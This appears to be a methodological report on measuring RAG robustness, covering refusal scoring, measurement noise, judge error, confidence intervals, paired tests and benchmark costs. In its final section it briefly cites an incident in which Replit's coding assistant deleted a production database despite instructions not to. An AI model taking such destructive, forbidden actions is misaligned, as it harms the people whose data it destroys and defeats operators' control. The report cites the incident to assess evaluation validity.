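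A tester can fix this by applying the penalty p, described earlier, to wrong answers. Replacing a refusal with a wrong answer then lowers the score, and NDR counts it as a failure. Scores now range from −p to 1, so their standard deviation can reach (1 + p)/2, and the ROR formula for each case becomes 1 − 2σ/(1 + p).

Whether refusing to answer counts as robust depends on the target. If the target is the share of correct answers, a refusal is a failure when the model would otherwise have been right and makes no difference when it would have been wrong. If the target is avoiding wrong answers, every refusal counts as a success, so a model that refuses everything is trivially robust, like the model that ignores documents.

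Tests also differ in how they score questions that the model can answer but the documents can't. FaithEval counts a refusal as correct, while RARE and Joren and colleagues count the right answer as correct. The second rule has a practical advantage, because a system that refused whenever its documents were insufficient would lose the answers it could have got right. The models tested by Joren and colleagues correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient documents. The models probably knew most of these answers from training. Others were answers to yes-or-no questions, which a guess would often get right, or to questions for which the models combined the documents with what they already knew.

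Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from two signals, the language model's stated confidence and whether the documents were sufficient. The system declines to answer when the predicted risk of error exceeds a threshold. Among the questions it still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10 percentage points for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, although the sufficiency signal added nothing for Gemma on one set of multi-step questions. An operator can move the threshold, so a raw refusal rate is weak evidence about a model, and it is fairer to compare models at the same share of questions answered.

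### What would make robustness a separate property

Designers of psychological tests require different measures of a supposed trait to agree with one another and not merely repeat a measure of something else. The same requirements apply to a robustness column reported beside accuracy.

Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness, which concerns performance under changed conditions, can't be reduced to generalisation, which is good performance on new data of the same kind as the training data. They add that generalisation is necessary for robustness to be worth discussing. The two concepts therefore differ, but models that generalise better could still nearly always be more robust. The various kinds of robustness can also share a definition without being a single trait, because a model that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another.

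Measures of the same kind of robustness often rank models differently. The strict and soft versions of RSR ranked the models in the same order, but this is a weak test because Cao and colleagues calculated both from the same answers. They also scored 50 of the long WixQA answers both by word overlap and by counting reference facts, which gives a better test. The Spearman correlations between the two rankings of 11 models were 0.79, 0.59 and 0.45 for the three robustness scores, so changing the scoring method noticeably changed the order even though the answers were the same.

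Different kinds of robustness correlate less strongly. Among the nine models in RARE, the correlation between query robustness and document robustness is only 0.08, calculated from the scores given earlier. Real-world retrieval robustness has a correlation of 0.28 with query robustness and 0.24 with document robustness. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and the conflict between RARE's prompt and its scoring rule may have lowered the correlations. But these figures do not support treating the three as one property.

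GPT-4o's results also vary between tests. It did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both ordinary Wikipedia passages and misleading Reddit posts, but in ClashEval it kept its correct answers less often than either Claude model. The tests may have used different versions of Claude, and their prompts differed: the prompt with the Reddit posts included a warning that the posts might be wrong. Even so, "resists false documents" seems too broad a description when the results depend this much on the documents and the prompt.

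The second requirement, that robustness should differ from accuracy, is harder to meet than it looks. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects that researchers mostly measure robustness through task scores such as accuracy, without a theoretical justification. Any measure based on such scores will partly overlap with accuracy.

One ClashEval measure fails the requirement and another partly meets it. Ranking the six models by how often they adopted a correct document gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy with correct documents, so a column for accepting corrections would not have changed any ranking. Ranking them by how often they kept a correct answer when given a wrong document gives a different order (τ = 0.6), but only because GPT-4o drops from first place to fourth. The near-tie between GPT-4o and Claude Opus on both plain accuracy figures is the best evidence here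 that resistance to false documents can vary separately from accuracy.

### One score or a profile

A further result from Wu and colleagues shows what a single robustness score can hide. They repeated the test on two models with four similar documents added to the original one. The figures are percentages, and those for one document differ slightly from the main results:

| | Claude Opus, 1 document | GPT-4o, 1 document | Claude Opus, 5 documents | GPT-4o, 5 documents |
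|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept own right answer | 60.8 | 35.5 | 61.8 | 53.5 |
| Adopted right document | 90.1 | 90.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Average | 75.5 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

With five documents the averages are almost equal, but Opus was better at resisting errors and GPT-4o was better at accepting corrections. If the document is the wrong side in a fraction w of conflicts, the two models do equally well when

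61.8w + 77.8(1 − w) = 53.5w + 86.8(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.52. A shop with carefully maintained help pages should have preferred GPT-4o, because most conflicts there would come from gaps in the model's knowledge. A service that searched open forums might have preferred Opus. Neither could have made this choice from the average.

A few scores suit this situation better than a single robustness figure. For most RAG systems, these would be accuracy with correct documents, the share of correct answers the model keeps when given false documents, and the rate of wrong answers when the answer is in neither the documents nor the model's own knowledge. An operator who expects to change the number or order of documents would add RSR or ROR. A system that must report what its documents say, such as one for reviewing contracts, needs faithfulness in place of the second score, because it would be a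 mistake for the model to keep its own answer when the documents disagree.

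## Whether the differences exceed measurement error

A buyer who sees a no-degradation rate (NDR) of 0.91 for one model and 0.89 for another needs to know whether a second test would rank them in the same order. A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, graders make mistakes, and a different sample of questions would give different scores. Any of these can produce a two-point gap between equally robust models.

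### Losses that retrieval did not cause

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, with or without retrieved documents. A tester runs it once without retrieval and once with retrieval. The model is right the first time and wrong the second with probability p(1 − p), and NDR counts this as a loss although the documents had no effect. The chance of a false loss is 9% at p = 0.9 and 25% at p = 0.5.

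Random variation also lowers retrieval size robustness (RSR) and retrieval order robustness (ROR). If p were the same for every question and all answers were independent, a model that retrieval didn't affect would score:

| p | NDR | RSR, six sizes | ROR, three orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

A model with 50% accuracy doesn't have to match the last row. If it answers the same half of the questions correctly every time, p is 1 on those questions and 0 on the rest, so there are no false losses. The false-loss rate is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this average the prediction variance and distinguishes it from the data variance, which comes from the choice of questions.

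For answers scored right or wrong, ROR puts an upper limit on this error. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, random variation alone makes the scores from three document orders disagree with probability 3p(1 − p), and real effects of order can only increase that. An ROR of 0.90 means the scores disagree in 10.6% of cases, so p(1 − p) averages at most 3.5%. If the model varies no more without documents than with them, random variation could account for up to about a third of the losses behind an NDR of 0.90.

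Cao and colleagues ran each set-up only once because of the cost. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word every time, but note that proprietary models still aren't deterministic. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of an open-weight model at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. The outputs differed because of how the server grouped requests for processing.

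Even a fully deterministic model can produce losses that have little to do with what the documents say. Suppose a model would answer a question correctly 55% of the time at an ordinary temperature, and every time at temperature 0. Adding any document changes the prompt, which could be enough to lower the 55% to 45% and make the model wrong every time at temperature 0.

The size of the random variation depends on the model. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, earlier researchers found that accuracy can change by a few points between repeated runs. Reasoning models varied most, because a small early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

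### Repeating the baseline

A tester can measure false losses by running the no-retrieval test twice and treating the second run as if it had used retrieval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls such a comparison a null test, because two samples from the same model have no true difference.

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right in the first baseline run and misses 30 of those in the second. If it misses 70 of the 600 with retrieval, that is about 40 more than random variation would explain. Further baseline runs make the estimate more precise. If a model answers a question m times and a share p̂ of the answers are correct, the estimate of p(1 − p) for that question is p̂(1 − p̂) · m/(m − 1).

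Subtracting expected false losses can also overcorrect. A question with p = 0.6 should produce a false loss 24% of the time, but it will produce none if the documents raise p to 1. Subtracting the 24% then gives a negative loss, which cancels real losses on other questions. Repeating the retrieval runs as well avoids this, because the tester can then compare p with and without documents on each question.

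Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, applied this kind of correction to a RAG system. They enlarged its collection of web pages from one part to seven and asked each version 400 questions from Natural Questions twice. According to a judge model, answers from the two versions disagreed in 21.1% of comparisons, while answers from the same version, with identical documents in the prompt, disagreed in 10.9%. About half of the apparent change was therefore the model's own variation. Exact string comparison gave disagreement rates of 81.2% and 74.8%, so most differences in the text were only in wording.

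Systems that plan their own searches vary more, because the documents they retrieve can change between runs. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, asked a system in use at Adobe 739 questions about software products, ten times each. The system found the correct page in 61.5% of runs on average, but in all ten runs for only 50.9% of questions and in at least one run for 69.4%. About 24% of pairs of answers to the same question differed in meaning, and in 44% of the differing pairs the runs first diverged in how they searched. Repeating only the no-retrieval baseline would miss this variation.

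### Errors in scoring

On short answers, pairs of the three judge models that Cao and colleagues used agreed 91.8% of the time on average. When three judges split on whether an answer is right, two of the three pairs disagree, so this average implies a split vote on about 12% of answers. Cao and colleagues measured agreement on all 610,500 short answers in the test, so the average seems to include easy cases in which the output contained the reference word for word. The judges' votes decided only the remaining answers, and the judges may have agreed less often on those.

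A consistent grading error doesn't necessarily affect measured robustness. If a judge rejects "S. Burton" both with and without retrieval, NDR stays the same. But documents can change how a model phrases its answer. If the model writes "Steve Burton" from memory and "S. Burton" after reading a cast list, the same judge will record a loss even though both answers name the same person.

Testing more questions doesn't remove such errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that when ordinary 95% confidence intervals ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, they contain the true value less often as the sample grows. The interval narrows around a score that still includes the judge's bias.

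Long answers are harder to score. With 11 models, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.62 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level. The three correlations between word-overlap and fact-count rankings on 50 WixQA questions were 0.79, 0.59 and 0.45, so only the first clearly differs from zero. The models may have been so close that small scoring differences changed their order. Switching to the softer version of RSR left the order unchanged, but only a second run could show whether it is repeatable.

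### The margin of error on one score

For a share s measured on N questions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 · √(s(1 − s)/N). An NDR of 0.85 on 1,891 questions has a margin of at most 1.6 points.

N has to be the number of questions, even though NDR uses 36 comparisons per question. All 36 share one baseline answer and many of the same documents, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Treating all 68,076 comparisons as independent would give a margin of 0.3 points, which could be six times too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites work showing that the correct margin for repeated measurements can be more than three times the one usually reported.

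Smaller sets give much wider margins. An RSR of 0.47 has a margin of up to 7 points on the 200 WixQA questions and up to 14 on the 50 that the judge models scored.

The formula also fails for scores near 0% or 100%. Yang and colleagues report a margin of ±0.0 for Qwen3-32B, which answered all 700 questions correctly with clean documents. They say they used the Wilson interval, which is designed for such cases, but that interval runs from 99.5% to 100%.

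None of these intervals corrects for false losses. If random variation lowers a model's NDR by three points, the interval will be centred three points too low.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

A tester who compares two models should give both the same questions and compare their results on each one. This pairing keeps questions that are hard for every model from adding noise to the difference. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At about 50% accuracy, two models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the tester treats their scores as unrelated, and by 8 points if the tester pairs them. If the tester also averages many answers per problem, the required difference falls to between 2 and 4 points.

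Suppose that models R and S answer the same 1,000 questions with and without retrieval, under one retrieval setting. Each question either gets worse with retrieval or doesn't:

| | Worse for S | Not worse for S |
|---|---|---|
| Worse for R | 50 | 20 |
| Not worse for R | 40 | 890 |

Model R loses 70 answers (NDR 0.93) and model S loses 90 (NDR 0.91). If the tester ignores the pairing, the margin of error on the two-point gap is 2.4 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

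McNemar's test uses only the 60 questions on which one model lost its answer and the other didn't. If the models were equally likely to lose an answer, these would split about 30 to 30. The test statistic is

z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.58

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in a hundred tests. The paired margin of error on the gap is 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

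The gap is therefore probably real, but the documents may not be the cause. If two baseline runs showed 30 false losses for model R and 50 for model S, each model would have 40 losses beyond its random variation, and the whole gap would come from model S being less consistent. An operator might still prefer model R, but a better retriever wouldn't help model S catch up.

Paired counts can reveal losses that overall accuracy doesn't show. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, three times per question and took the majority answer. Retrieval corrected 156 wrong answers but made 145 correct ones wrong. McNemar's test gave p = 0.56, so the net gain of 11 was well within what chance could produce. But the model's repeated answers agreed more than 99% of the time, so random variation between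 runs can explain few of the 145 losses.

The test also depends on how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 169 radiology questions to 34 models with and without retrieved evidence. GPT-5.2's net gain of 13 correct answers was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but MiMo-V2-Flash's net gain of 14 was not (p = 0.063), presumably because more of its answers changed in each direction. Accuracy changed significantly for only 11 of the 34 models.

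Farajiamiri and colleagues adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, and rankings need the same adjustment. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so at a 5% threshold, about three pairs would appear to differ even if all the models were equally robust.

### How often a ranking holds

A tester can check a whole ranking by resampling the questions, a method called the bootstrap. A program draws 1,891 questions at random from the original 1,891, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every model's full set of answers to each drawn question, recalculates the scores and ranks the models again. After several thousand repetitions, the tester can report how often each model came first, or how often one model beat another.

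Model R would beat model S in more than 99% of such resamples. If the test had only 200 questions with results in the same proportions, model R would win in roughly 85% of resamples, and a buyer might treat the two models as tied.

Without individual answers, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of the difference between two similar models is about √(a(1 − a)/N), where a is their accuracy and N is the number of questions. At 70% accuracy on 1,891 questions, differences below about 2 points are doubtful. Wang tested the rule only on accuracy, so it may not hold for robustness scores.

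Large effects are much easier to establish than small gaps between models. In *How You Ask Matters!* (2026), a study of RAG with reworded questions, the accuracy drop on human-rewritten questions was large compared with the variation across three runs. Likewise, no reasonable margin of error could explain the 45-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B in RAGStress when the models were given false documents. The gaps of a point or two on ordinary retrieval, however, need repeated runs.

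### What the measurements cost

The test by Cao and colleagues covers 36 combinations of size, order and retriever, plus the baseline, so each model answers every question 37 times, for a total of 69,967 answers. The prompts for one question contain up to 1,590 documents, or about 3 million for the whole test.

A tester could save money in several ways:

| Plan | Answers per question | Documents per question | What is lost |
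|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 37 | 1,590 | |
| Omit 75 and 100 documents | 25 | 540 | Evidence on very long prompts |
| Use one retriever | 19 | 795 | Evidence that results hold for another search method |
| Use only the retriever's order | 13 | 530 | ROR |

Omitting the two largest retrieval sizes removes a third of the runs but two thirds of the text. An operator who never retrieves more than 50 documents loses nothing by omitting them.

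A smaller plan could also measure random variation. With one retriever, the tester would run 5, 25 and 100 documents in the original order, then run 25 documents once in each of the other two orders and twice more in the original order. Three baseline runs bring the total to ten answers per question. This plan wouldn't show whether order matters more in longer prompts. Its RSR also wouldn't be comparable to one measured with six sizes, because it would tend to be higher when each answer has fewer earlier results to match.

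The savings could go towards more questions. Seventy thousand answers would cover 7,000 questions at ten answers each, which would nearly halve the margins of error. Repeating answers to the same questions narrows the margins only up to a point, because it reduces prediction variance but not data variance. Finding enough questions would be difficult, since specialised sets such as WixQA may have only a few hundred.

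### Artificial errors, natural errors and failures in use

A precise score can still be a poor predictor of how a model will behave in a working system. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compared artificial test documents with web text retrieved for real claims. The artificial sets exaggerated features that are rare in retrieved text, which inflated the measured influence of documents on models' answers. A model that accepts a direct false statement in a test may therefore be less easily misled by the vaguer errors on real pages.

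Serious errors are rare in natural documents. If retrieval returns a false document for 1% of questions, a test of 1,891 questions contains about 19 such cases. A loss rate of 50% on 19 cases has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points, too wide to separate most models. By inserting artificial errors, a tester can create hundreds of cases and know exactly what is wrong in each.

Tests with natural documents show how often a given collection causes problems, while tests with artificial ones show which models handle those problems better. Yang and colleagues claim only the second use for RAGStress, which they say is useful for comparing systems and kinds of error but doesn't forecast failure rates in any particular system.

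Even that comparison needs checking against failures in use, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so. Rabanser and colleagues cite AI agents that failed after release, such as Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. These incidents show that good results before release don't prevent serious failures, but they don't show that a robustness score would have predicted them. Gupta and colleagues measured a system that people use, but they tested only that system, used prepared questions, and didn't compare its results with a robustness benchmark.

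A proper check would score several models on a benchmark, run them on the same stream of users' questions, and have people grade the answers before and after real changes to the document collection. If the models with high robustness scores lost fewer correct answers than others of equal accuracy, the scores would have some predictive value. One company could start with two models and a few thousand logged questions, but estimating how strong the relation is would take many more models.
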